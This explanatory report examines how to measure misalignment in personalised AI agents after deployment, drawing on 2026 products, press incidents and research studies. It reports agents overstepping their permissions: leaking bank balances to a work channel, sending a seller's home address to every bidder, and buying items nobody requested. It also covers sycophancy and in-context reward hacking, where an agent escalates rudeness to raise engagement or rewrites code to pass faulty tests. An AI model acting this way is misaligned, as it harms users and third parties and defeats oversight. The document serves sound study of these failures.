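# Measuring misalignment in personalised AI agents after deployment

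## Personalised AI agents and what it means for one to be misaligned

A personalised AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for one person, using that person's instructions, accounts and stored history. It might answer email, book a flight or pay a bill, often while its user is busy with something else. Large numbers of people began using these agents in the second half of 2026. An agent is misaligned when it behaves in a way that its user, or other people it affects, would not accept. Measuring misalignment after deployment means finding out how often this happens, to whom and why, among agents that are already in use and that each user has set up differently.

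### Model, agent and configuration

Every personalised AI agent contains a model, a large neural network that takes in text or images and produces a continuation. Training a model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers, and a company normally runs the same weights for many users. On its own, a model only produces output for someone to read. An agent combines the model with software that turns some of that output into action. The software gives the model a list of available tools, such as a browser, a mail account or a payment service. When the model outputs a request to use one, the software carries out the request and returns the result. This repeats until the task ends or the agent stops to ask its user something.

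Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* contrasts agents with ordinary chatbots, which wait for a question and can describe how to do a task. An agent can start work on a schedule or a trigger, and it opens the apps and does the task itself. It also keeps a long-running profile of its user, so preferences carry over from one job to the next.

That profile is one part of the agent's configuration, which is everything that shapes its behaviour apart from the model's weights. Users control several layers of it. They can write standing instructions, which apply to every task. The help index for OpenAI's *ChatGPT* lists custom instructions alongside settings for warmth, formality of layout and use of emoji. Users also build up a memory, partly unintentionally, because the agent takes notes from conversations. They connect accounts and grant the agent permissions over them. With some products,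 they can also teach routines by demonstration. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), a user can ask the agent to follow along while they do a job, and it then saves the steps and repeats them on its own.

Connecting an account to an agent and setting the agent's permissions are separate steps. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* defines app permissions as the settings that determine when ChatGPT may read from a connected account or act through it. These settings do not connect the account, change what its provider allows, or override an employer's policy. Whether an agent can send a particular email may therefore depend on four separate decisions that the user made at different times or that somebody else made for them.

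Fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model further on chosen examples, which changes the model's weights but not the agent's configuration. It is also much rarer. None of the companies behind the three agents described below offered it at launch. Meta lets people opt out of having their interactions used to train its models, but that training is for models that everyone shares.

### The agents of autumn 2026

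SpaceXAI launched Grok Bot on 11 August 2026, as a beta for subscribers to some of its more expensive plans. A user typically runs several bots, each with its own job, and may put one in charge of the rest. The bots share one cloud computer, and exchange messages and context without the user's involvement. SpaceXAI says they come back to the user only when something needs approval, and learn from experience when to ask and when to carry on.

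Meta's Muse followed on 8 September, first in the United States and free for most uses. *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that runs on a dedicated virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's cloud, and keeps working after the user closes the app. Users choose which apps it connects to and whether it can send email or only read it. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Users can see a list of everything Muse has done and plans to do, and can tell it to forget things. Muse passed 2.5 million downloads within weeks, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by Reuters and cited by Hindustan Times.

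OpenAI introduced its agents, called dots, on 29 September. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives the dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. Access began with Pro and Business Premium subscribers aged 18 and over, but excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) adds that users sort actions into those the dot may take alone, those that need approval and those it may never take. Between assignments, a dot does research unprompted, using read-only connections. Mint's *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf*, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that a dot always needs the user's explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data.

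Similar agents, Lindy, Manus and OpenClaw, came earlier, the first of them in 2024, and Google has its own always-on agent, Gemini Spark. In the 2026 products, much of each agent's behaviour is left to its owner, which matters for measurement. Every dot ran on the same model at launch, GPT-6 Astra. If one dot emails a client without asking and another does not, the cause is probably something their users wrote, connected, allowed or once mentioned, though chance plays some part too, since a model can respond differently to the same input.

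### Four reported failures

In a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Mint, Katherine Bindley reported that Shane Mac, chief executive of a Nashville startup, ran two Grok Bot agents. One, which he named "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts; the other, "Chief of Staff", had access to Slack, his company's workplace chat. An employee told him that his checking and savings balances had appeared in a team channel, along with the costs of a house project and his recurring bills. Mac had believed that personal and work were separate. He later wrote that the agent had confused chat groups with similar names and had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly", and that the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

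Read-only access worked in the narrow sense that no money moved. It restricts what an agent can do to the bank account, but not where the agent can send what it has read. A second permission, to post in Slack, was enough to turn private figures into a company announcement. Giving the two agents different names did not isolate them from each other either, because Grok Bot's agents can pass context between them. It is unclear from Mac's account whether the balances were shared that way.

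In the second case, Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, asked Muse to help him sell things on Facebook Marketplace. According to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, Robb first complained that the agent had given his home address to a stranger, without permission, for a sale he never agreed to. After his posts spread widely and a Meta executive, David Singleton, got involved, Robb corrected his account. Muse had drafted a reply template that contained the pickup address, and he had chosen "allow always" rather than "allow one time". He expected the agent to check with him before it used the template, but it sent the address to everyone who made an offer.

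Annica Benning, who works in communications in San Francisco, had returned a swimsuit and asked an agent from the startup Instinct to show her alternatives from the same site. The agent sent her a link to approve its selection. Mint reported that she never approved it but then received an email confirming that she had bought a bikini. According to Benning, the approval step covers credit cards, whereas this purchase used store credit. Her explanation fits what she saw, but it did not come from Instinct.

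In the fourth case, the agent's behaviour affected Resy, a restaurant booking service, and other diners as well as its owner. Resy, which does not allow unapproved bots, banned a New York venture capitalist after his Instinct agent queried the service "hundreds of times every hour of the day" in search of a table, according to a CNN report cited by Hindustan Times. The owner lost his account, Resy had to handle the traffic, and other diners were competing for the same tables with a program that searched around the clock.

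### Where error ends and misalignment begins

Some failures are plainly errors. A mother in Austin had Muse organise her son's birthday party, and the agent merged two invited children with the same first name into one entry on the guest list. It was doing what she had asked, but did it badly. One way to tell errors from misalignment is to imagine a more competent agent with the same aim. The failure was an error if that agent would have avoided it. It counts as misalignment if that agent would have done the same thing faster and the user or an affected outsider would still have refused it.

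By that test, Mac's case is an error, at least on the facts he gave, because an agent better at telling two chat groups apart would have posted to the right one. But the case could also reasonably be classified as misalignment. An agent that has somebody's bank balances and an ambiguous instruction can stop and ask. Going ahead anyway reflects how much weight the agent gives to a possible disclosure, and better name-matching would not change that.

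Benning's case is the clearest instance of misalignment, because she asked to see options and the agent spent her credit. A missing safeguard in the approval step explains why nothing stopped the purchase, but the agent still attempted a purchase that nobody had requested. This would count as an error instead only if the software had wrongly recorded an approval.

Robb's case divides opinion most. The agent sent exactly the message it had prepared, so more skill would have changed nothing, and Robb would have refused if it had asked him. The case therefore counts as misalignment under the definition used here, although the cause was a permission he misread rather than a fault in the model. One objection is that the agent did have permission. Robb himself concluded that it had not gone rogue, and a company could fairly protest that it cannot be answerable for every button a customer presses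 without thinking. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, addressed this objection after a similar dispute. He found that Muse's Mac app had synced his text messages although he was certain he had denied it access, and Singleton answered that syncing happens only if the user opts in. Engadget quotes Aten's reply that, even if that is so, "You should not design your system in a way that people end up surprised".

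The two sides largely agree on the facts but disagree about the standard. Robb's case counts as correct behaviour under the permission on record, which any engineer can confirm from the logs, but as a failure if the standard is what the user understood himself to be allowing. Judging the case by that second standard requires evidence beyond the logs. A company that counts only breaches of recorded permission will report fewer failures than its users experience.

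OpenAI's published concerns are closer to the first standard. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which one of its safety executives said had fallen slightly short of the standard for keeping to its task and permissions. Mint reported that the company also tested dots in situations where their authorisation changes partway through a series of tasks, and found some moderate scope violations but no severe ones. Such tests would catch an agent that bought a bikini unasked, but not one that gave out Robb's address.

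Effects on third parties complicate the count further. The Resy customer presumably wanted his agent to keep trying, so from his point of view it was doing its job until the ban. It counts as misaligned because of its effect on others. An agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation to free a place for its owner would do the same kind of harm more directly, and few people would defend it. But an outsider's complaint needs some basis beyond inconvenience or lost business before the agent counts as misaligned, and what that basis should be is open to argument. When Amazon blocked Muse from its site on 20 September, citing its terms of service, a shopper who had sent Muse there to compare prices might reasonably have seen the block as a commercial dispute between two large companies.

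### The terms of measurement

A static test is a fixed set of tasks that someone runs on a model or an agent at one moment, usually before release. OpenAI's tests of changing authorisation are an example. Measurement after deployment starts from the trace, which is the ordered record of what an agent read, reasoned, called and changed during a task. A monitor is an automated check that reads traces, or signals from inside the model, while agents run, and flags suspect behaviour. Meta's Sentinel does something close to this and can also withhold approval. An audit is a periodic examination of an agent, or of the monitoring system itself, by the company or by outsiders. The "audit trail" that Muse shows its users is a trace by these definitions, whether or not anyone has audited it. A fleet is all the personalised agents that one company runs.

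Four rates describe how well a monitor works, and invented numbers show how they fit together. Suppose a fleet completes 100,000 tasks and misbehaves in 100 of them. The base rate, the share of all cases that are bad, is 0.1%. Suppose the monitor flags 90 of the 100 bad tasks. Its recall, the share of bad cases that it flags, is 90%. Suppose it also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless tasks, which comes to 999. That 1% is its false-positive rate. The monitor has now raised 1,089 flags, of which 90 are right, so its precision, the share of flagged cases that are bad, is about 8%. In general:

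precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

A monitor that sounds accurate can thus be wrong in eleven of every twelve cases it flags, only because the behaviour it looks for is rare. Recall is the hardest of the four to establish in practice, because it requires knowing how many bad cases the monitor missed.

We cannot estimate how often agents fail from the four failures above. They came to light because an employee spoke up, a shop sent a receipt, a man with an audience posted a complaint and a booking service banned a customer. Nobody has published how many similar failures went unnoticed, or how many tasks went well over the same period. Benning told Bindley that her agent works perfectly 90% of the time, but this is her impression of a single agent.

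### Why customisation makes measurement hard

Customised behaviour depends on one user's configuration. Robb's address went out because a template contained it and a permission never expired. Benning's purchase, if she is right about the cause, depended on a balance of store credit at a particular shop. The same model with other settings would have done neither. There are also very many possible settings. With the three options that OpenAI offers (act alone, ask first, never), ten kinds of action allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different sets of rules, even before counting written instructions and the agent's memory.

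Failures are also spread thinly across users. If a certain combination of settings went wrong for one user in 10,000, and every download of Muse represented an active user, about 250 people across the country would be affected. Each would see at most one odd event and have no way of knowing about the other 249. Some would notice nothing, especially if they had stopped checking the agent's work. SpaceXAI approvingly quotes an employee who showed Grok Bot a workflow once and does not check the results, trusting it to run "forever".

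The agents also keep changing. Their memory grows, their routines accumulate, and users loosen permissions as they grow more confident. OpenAI changes them too. In the last week of October, a month after dots launched, it added a plugin that lets ChatGPT read iCloud mail and update iCloud calendars. It also began letting dots in the United States text their owners unprompted, with the same memory and plugins as in the app.

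## Why a test of the model does not show how each user's agent will behave

Before releasing an agent, a company can run the underlying model through thousands of prepared tasks and count the failures. Users then add their own instructions, memories, accounts and permissions, which those tests did not include. The results predict a particular user's agent's behaviour well only if these additions have little effect on what the model does.

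Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the problem in a compact form. They write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model's weights. S is the scaffolding, which includes the prompt, memory, retrieval, user interface and tools around the model. C is the context of use, meaning who the users are, what tasks they bring and who oversees the work. For a personalised agent, S is the user's configuration plus the software the company sets up identically for everyone.

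If S or C affects behaviour, two systems with the same weights can behave differently, and no test of the weights alone can tell them apart. Statisticians would call B non-identifiable in this case, because the evidence about M fits more than one value of B. That evidence is enough to determine B only if S and C are the same in the test as in use, or if they do not affect the behaviour in question.

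Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of two clinical systems built on one model. Deployment A passes each question straight to the model and returns its first answer. Deployment B makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When a clinician asks about a drug interaction, B could catch an allergy that A never asks about, but a test of the model's weights would give both deployments the same score.

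The clinical example has only two designs, and whoever built each one could test it. With personalised agents, S differs for every user, and the company running the tests wrote only part of it. The reply template and the "allow always" permission that led Muse to give out Matt Robb's address existed only in his S.

The equation shows that a gap between test and use is possible, but not that it is large. If users' settings changed only an agent's tone, a test of the model would still predict the agent's safety well. We therefore need evidence of how much settings change behaviour. Because an agent's behaviour also varies by chance, a difference between two users' agents is evidence of an effect of their settings only if it exceeds the difference between repeated runs of one agent.

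### What existing benchmarks score

Vishwarupe and colleagues first checked what existing tests measure. They chose ten influential benchmarks (published sets of tasks with a scoring method) and added JudgeBench, a test of AI graders, as a control. Two trained coders from outside the author team read the documentation and scored each benchmark on eight properties, including clarifying vague requests, letting users steer the work, helping users check the result, and adapting to a particular user. A score of 0 meant that the benchmark did not measure the property, and a score of 2 meant that it measured the property explicitly.

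None of the eleven benchmarks scored above 0 for helping users check a result. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools under a set of policies, scored 1 for letting users steer. For adapting to a particular user, CURATe, which tests whether an assistant remembers safety-critical facts about its user, scored 2, τ-bench scored 1, and the other nine scored 0. The same coders later scored five more benchmarks, which all got 0 on these three properties.

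Using real users' questions is not enough to make a test show how each user's agent will behave. WildBench takes its 1,024 tasks from more than a million real chatbot conversations, but it grades a single response to each task and scored 0 for adapting to the user.

The coders agreed on 81 of the 88 scores in the main audit, though they agreed less often about what counts as testing clarification. The choice of properties is more open to dispute. Vishwarupe and colleagues took the properties from research on how people work with computers, and they accept that a list drawn from another field would produce a different audit. They also looked only at published benchmarks, while companies monitor their own deployed systems. They respond that clicks, retention and completed tasks measure whether a system serves the company's goals, not whether it serves the user's. That is a fair criticism of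 those measures, but a company that reads its agents' traces can learn much more than it could from clicks.

The audit could not show whether the missing measurements would have mattered, so the paper also reports a small experiment. It used fifteen prompts on medical, legal and technical questions. Twelve left out something important, and the other three were complete. Three models answered every prompt under four different system prompts, which are instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The first was a plain chatbot prompt. The other three told the model, respectively, to ask for missing details first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, and to state its confidence and assumptions along with ways to check the answer. Two coders scored the 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 without knowing which system prompt had been used.

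The table gives the average score for helping the user check the answer, on the twelve incomplete prompts.

| Model | Plain | Ask first | Plan and confirm | Support checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With the last system prompt, Claude went from a low score to the maximum on all twelve questions. GPT-4o's average did not change. Llama scored highest with the plain prompt, although the variation among its four scores could be due to chance (p = 0.063). An instruction's effect therefore depends on the model, so a company that replaces its model cannot assume that its old instructions will still work the same way. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, proposes reporting the share of intended models on which testers have tried an agent.

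Each average in the table is based on only twelve answers, and the researchers designed the system prompts to make a difference. They did not vary memory, permissions or tools. They also claim that evidence about a model gives an upper bound for claims about a deployed system. If that bound applies to scores, Claude's result contradicts it, because the model scored much higher with the added instruction than it did on its own. A user's configuration can therefore make an agent safer than the bare model as well as less safe.

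### The same questions in 800 people's accounts

*The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) reports answers from the real accounts of 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users recruited in the United States. Each person logged in, pasted thirteen questions into the chatbot and copied the answers into a survey. Nine questions asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants and credit cards. Two came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and two from ETHICS, which asks for simple moral judgements.

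For comparison, the researchers repeatedly put the same questions to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through a programming interface. These runs were stateless, meaning the model had no account, memory or earlier conversation to draw on. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, to 1. The stateless runs differed only by chance, so the spread in their answers measures ordinary randomness.

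Answers from users' accounts varied more than those from stateless runs on all nine recommendation questions. When asked for companies the user might like, the model recommended Tesla in 93% of stateless runs and Patagonia in 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in users' accounts. Even if each percentage came from only 100 answers, chance would typically shift it by ten points or less, so chance cannot explain gaps of more than fifty points.

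Personalisation may not explain all of that gap, however. The chat products may include company instructions that the programming interface lacks, and users asked their questions from different places at different times. Participants were told to start a new chat for each question, but the preprint *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) reports that four of the 32 usable chat links inspected contained earlier conversation. Of the 1,606 people who began the survey, only 800 finished it, and some of those who left did not want to log in to a chatbot account.

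More varied recommendations can be reasonable, since people like different companies. Variation on the MMLU questions is more troubling because the right answer does not depend on who is asking, yet the answers to one question included all four options across users. But the researchers deliberately chose questions on which the stateless answers already varied, and two such questions are not a sound basis for estimating how often personalisation leads to a wrong answer.

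A larger test with simulated users gave the models 514 MMLU questions, along with either a stranger's conversation history or an invented profile. On 23% of the questions, at least one of GPT-4o mini's ten simulated users with a history got an answer that had not appeared in ten stateless runs. With profiles, the figure was 13%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 25% with histories and 22% with profiles.

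Some of those new answers would have appeared without personalisation. If a model gives a certain answer one time in twenty, there is about a 24% chance that the answer is missing from one batch of ten runs and present in the next. Gemini's overall scores are better evidence of an effect from personalisation, because its simulated users scored consistently lower than any of the stateless runs. The spread across simulated users was about as large as the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. A difference of that size can reorder a ranking, but it is much smaller than the change in recommendations.

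### What a user profile changes

The field study could not separate the effect of a user's profile from that of past conversations. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. Each test case contained a user profile, a memory of earlier conversations and a question. The profile listed ten attributes, including age, profession, health and emotional state. Thirteen models answered the questions with no information about the user, with the profile alone, with retrieved memories alone, and with both.

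The researchers looked for three problems. Irrelevant personalisation means bringing in personal details that the question does not call for. Preference narrowing means leaving out options that would have been useful to the user. Sycophancy means siding with users who are in the wrong, or dropping a neutral view to match their preferences. Each score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for each model.

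| Problem | What the score measures | No user information | Profile and memory | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personalisation | An AI judge's rating of how well the answer avoids needless personal details | 100 | 54 | 45.9 |
| Preference narrowing | Share of the options useful to this user that the answers include | 81 | 40 | 41.7 |
| Sycophancy | An AI judge's rating of how well the answer resists drifting towards the user's view | 87 | 25 | 61.7 |

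The paper's summary describes these falls as an "average degradation" of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%, but the figures are differences in points on three separate scales, averaged over thirteen models. They do not mean that 61.7% of answers were sycophantic, or that personalisation harmed 45.9% of users. The starting score of 100 in the first comparison is also nearly automatic, because a model that has no information about its user has no personal details to bring in.

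Many of the irrelevant details were harmless. In one test, the profile described a retired police officer and the question was what GDP measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained it correctly, then added that economists use GDP much as a city uses crime statistics to measure safety. Accuracy on questions with a fixed answer fell by 4.3% at most. Narrowing the options could do more harm, because a user can't tell when the model has left out a suitable one.

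With profile and memory together, GPT-5.4-mini still scored 96.5 for avoiding irrelevant details, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6. Telling Haiku to consider first whether it needed the personal information raised its score to 91.0. The same instruction helped much less with narrowing, where Haiku's score rose only from 30.6 to 38.9.

Six people checked the automated judgements on a sample of 102 cases and agreed with them 84% to 90% of the time, depending on the problem. The researchers invented memories that resembled the question's subject but didn't help to answer it. Some of the profiles came from real Reddit posts, but the researchers kept only profiles with all ten attributes. Profiles in real products are probably less complete, and real memories are often useful. Wang, Wu and colleagues present the results as a stress test. The models only answered questions and did not use tools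 to act for users.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested fourteen models on 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular invented user when it should not. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. As a control, the study also tried a different user's profile, which hardly changed the rate.

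So the effect depends on how well the profile fits the message, and a company that attaches stock profiles to standard questions could easily miss it. The Meta figure is far smaller than 61.7 mainly because Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted answers that failed to challenge a claim when they should have, whereas the thirteen-model study graded how far answers leaned towards the user. The Meta study used only invented users, and neither study gives a rate for agents in use.

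### Twenty switches in eight tests

There seem to be too many possible configurations for a company to test them all. Twenty settings with two options each allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one minute per test, one computer would take about two years to try each combination once.

Software testers can avoid trying every combination of settings by using a covering array, a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any small group of settings. An array that covers pairs includes all four possibilities for any two switches: both off, both on, and either one on without the other. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that build such arrays automatically.

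Eight tests are enough to cover every on/off combination for each pair of twenty switches. The first test has every switch off, which covers "both off" for every pair. In the other seven tests, each switch is on exactly four times, and no two switches are on in the same four tests. Any two groups of four tests out of seven must overlap, so every pair is on together at least once. Since the two groups are different but equally large, each switch is also on at least once while the other is off. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so eight tests are enough for up to 35 switches.

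*TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, explains that the method assumes most failures involve only a few factors. This is often plausible for permissions. Shane Mac's leak took two permissions, one to read from the bank and one to post in Slack. A release test with default settings might never turn both on, but a covering array would do so at least once in eight tests. It is therefore a precaution that takes little effort for any company that lets users turn settings on and off.

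Testing every pair of settings can still miss some failures, even among on/off switches. Four switches have sixteen combinations, so eight tests can cover at most half of them. An agent may also fail in only some runs of the same test, so running each test once gives little evidence. Running more tests addresses both problems.

Free-text memory is harder to cover because a covering array needs a list of factors, each with a limited set of values, and testers have to impose that list themselves. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a paper on systems that answer questions about images, notes that how testers divide an input into factors determines what the array guarantees. Testers could divide an agent's memory into yes-or-no categories, such as whether it mentions the user's health or sets a spending limit. Eight tests would then cover every pair of categories, but not everything a user might have written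 within a category.

Suppose one user's memory contains "prefers short messages" and another's contains "hates being asked twice". A tester might reasonably put both in one category, as preferences about communication, but only the second seems likely to make an agent skip an approval. To separate them, the tester would have to know beforehand which differences in wording change the agent's behaviour, which is what the tester is trying to find out. Mac's case had the same difficulty. Turning on both permissions would not have exposed the failure unless the test also included an ambiguous instruction and two chat groups with similar names.

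Testers could therefore cope with the number of possible memories if they knew which differences changed an agent's behaviour. Most changes of wording probably make no difference, and testers could treat the rest as switches. Without that knowledge, they can test on a sample of realistic users, but realism is difficult to judge. In the 800-user study, simulated profiles tended to produce even more varied recommendations than real accounts did, so variety alone does not show that test users resemble real ones. Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask companies to give researchers anonymised profiles, or synthetic ones with a similar mix of users. With good samples, a company could estimate how often its fleet fails, but Mac still could not tell whether his own agents were about to fail, and their memory would keep changing after the test.

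### What static tests still do well

Agents in a fleet usually share a model and much of the company's software, and static tests are good at finding defects in those shared parts. A defect that appears under every configuration will appear under whichever one the tester chooses, so the company can find it before anyone uses the agent, and a single fix helps every user. OpenAI did not need any user's personal settings to find the shortfall that led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

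Many failures that seem specific to one user also affect others. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested 1,000 queries that had produced sycophantic answers, each under 20 different personalisation conditions. For 57.8% of the queries, at least three quarters of the test users got a sycophantic answer. Only 5.5% of the queries affected a quarter of the users or fewer. These figures probably overstate how many kinds of failure are shared, because a query that causes sycophancy for most users is more likely to enter the sample. Even so, a handful of test profiles would have exposed most of these failures.

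In the same study, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side when the researchers reversed the preference in a user's profile. A static test can establish the shared defect, that the model bends towards its user's preferences, but a tester needs a particular person's profile to know what the model will recommend to them.

The main objection to replacing static tests is that they are easier to repeat and to compare between companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and propose that testers run every model under a few standard configurations and state which combinations of model, configuration and context their results cover. Safety claims would then be more precise, but they would still cover only the standard configurations. To learn how Robb's agent would have treated his address, someone would have had to run it with his template and permissions, ideally alongside a copy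 without them.

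## How an agent's behaviour changes after it is set up

Even a test of Matt Robb's agent with his exact template and permissions would have described it only as it was that day. Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour over time. The equation for deployed behaviour, B = f(M, S, C), can represent drift if each term carries a time t:

B_t = f(M_t, S_t, C_t)

An agent's behaviour can change after setup when the company replaces its model, when its memory grows, or when its user grants new permissions. It can also change when the user brings different tasks or stops checking the results. The agent's own actions can affect its later behaviour too, because it writes to its own memory and acts on accounts that it will read again later.

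Drift can be an improvement, as when an agent learns to keep emails short for a user who likes them short. Measuring misalignment therefore requires more than measuring change, because someone must also judge whether the new behaviour is acceptable.

The evidence is stronger for some kinds of drift than for others. Press reports and company announcements describe real users whose permissions widened or who stopped checking. Researchers have used real people's conversations to test the effects of long histories and replacement models. The clearest evidence on feedback loops and on goals carried through memory comes from experiments, and the estimates of how fast agents drift come from simulations.

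### Memory that the agent rewrites

Early agents kept a log of recent dialogue and discarded the oldest part when the log grew too long. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes newer systems in which the agent itself decides when to add, update, delete or look up a memory. Many systems also replace a detailed record with a short summary once the details no longer seem necessary. The agent then works from the summary and may later summarise that too.

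Facts can become less accurate each time an agent summarises its memory, which Lam and colleagues call semantic drift. Suppose a user tells her agent in March not to book morning meetings while her daughter is in hospital. The agent's first summary might say that she avoids morning meetings during family illness, and the next that she prefers not to meet in the morning. In September, the agent turns down breakfast with an important client. Each summary reasonably shortened the one before, and the September trace would show the agent following its memory correctly. An observer would need the conversation from March to find the lost condition. Restoring an earlier copy of the memory would help only if somebody knew when the condition disappeared.

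Some systems let old memories fade. One formula that Lam and colleagues adopt gives each memory a weight

w = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

Here Δτ is the time since the agent last retrieved the memory, η sets how long memories last, and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, an unused memory keeps 37% of its weight after 30 days and 5% after 90. But each retrieval resets Δτ to zero. A mistaken preference that the agent retrieves once a week would never fall below 79%, so the errors that affect behaviour most often also persist. Lam and colleagues present a conceptual framework that explains how memory could go wrong but not how often it does.

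### What two weeks of conversation did to five models

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Shomik Jain at MIT, measured how a long conversation history affects a model's willingness to tell users that they are wrong. The researchers asked 38 US college students to use a study chatbot instead of their usual one for about two weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's queries in one continuous conversation. Students made 90 queries on average, with a range of 14 to 277.

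The researchers then gave these conversations to five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to have behaved badly. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

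Each model answered without context, with a student's raw history, and with a memory profile, a summary of the student drawn from that history. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Raw history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
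| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation it was based on. The profile itself may not explain all of this difference, because it came with an instruction to personalise the answer and the raw history did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user in the context. Llama's result with raw history is also less reliable, because the researchers had to exclude 38% of the histories after the model responded to them with nonsense.

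Some of the increase did not depend on personal information about the user. When the researchers filled the context with artificial conversations that contained no personal details, sycophancy rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Jain suggests in MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. An agent could therefore become more agreeable with use even if it learned nothing about its owner.

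The study found a different pattern for the mirroring of beliefs, which rose only when the model could accurately infer a student's politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on US political topics, with and without a student's history, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. History alone made no significant difference. An inference that the student judged "very accurate" raised the rating by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, compared with cases where the model inferred nothing.

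The conversations came from real people, but the researchers ran the tests outside any commercial product, and the models gave advice rather than acting through tools. The researchers compared answers with and without the accumulated context but did not track changes from week to week, so the results show that a history can change behaviour, but not how quickly. Jain and colleagues hypothesise that mirroring grows stronger over longer periods.

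### Feedback loops that need no training

Reward hacking usually happens during training. A model finds a way to score well on the measured goal without doing what its designers wanted, and training then builds that behaviour into its weights. In-context reward hacking produces a similar result while the weights stay fixed. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, explains it through the feedback loop that every deployed agent works in. The agent acts, and the result becomes part of its next input. If the agent keeps adjusting to what worked, it is optimising for a goal even though nobody is training it.

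*LCO* (2026), a paper on making agents safer, gives a formal definition. Let u be the user's instruction and τ_t the record of actions and observations up to step t. R_h is a person's rating of how helpful that record is, and R_s is a rating of how safe it is. In-context reward hacking occurs when

R_h(u, τ_t) > R_h(u, τ_1) and R_s(u, τ_t) < R_s(u, τ_1)

An agent can become better at its task and less safe after it is set up. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes social media posts more toxic to increase engagement.

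Suppose a potter asks her agent to get more replies to her posts. A polite post gets ten replies, and one that teases a rival gets thirty. The agent records that teasing works, and its next post is ruder. After two weeks it is insulting the rival by name. Someone who only counted replies would see steady progress and miss the worsening tone, which is visible when the posts are read in order. A static test in which the same model writes a single post would probably produce a polite one.

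*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) ran a controlled study of a model that repeatedly revised its work using another model's scores. It found that the scores can rise while quality, as users would judge it, stagnates or falls. With GPT-3.5, the problem was smaller when the writing and judging models did not share the same context. This suggests a risk for any agent that grades its own work, because it normally sees its own history when it does so. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to long-running agents that decide when a job is complete. Their own verdict is a proxy for the real outcome, and a more capable agent may become better at satisfying the verdict without achieving the outcome.

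More recent models still have this problem. *COBALT* (2026) gave models coding tasks with some incorrect test cases and found considerable in-context reward hacking as the models revised their code to fit the feedback. Adding such faulty feedback to the training data reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

The Instinct agent that queried Resy hundreds of times an hour shows what the result might look like with a real user. It pursued a measurable goal, a free table, in a way that disadvantaged other people. But the reported rate doesn't show whether failed searches led the agent to search more often or it had searched that often from the start. Only a trace covering the whole period could show which happened.

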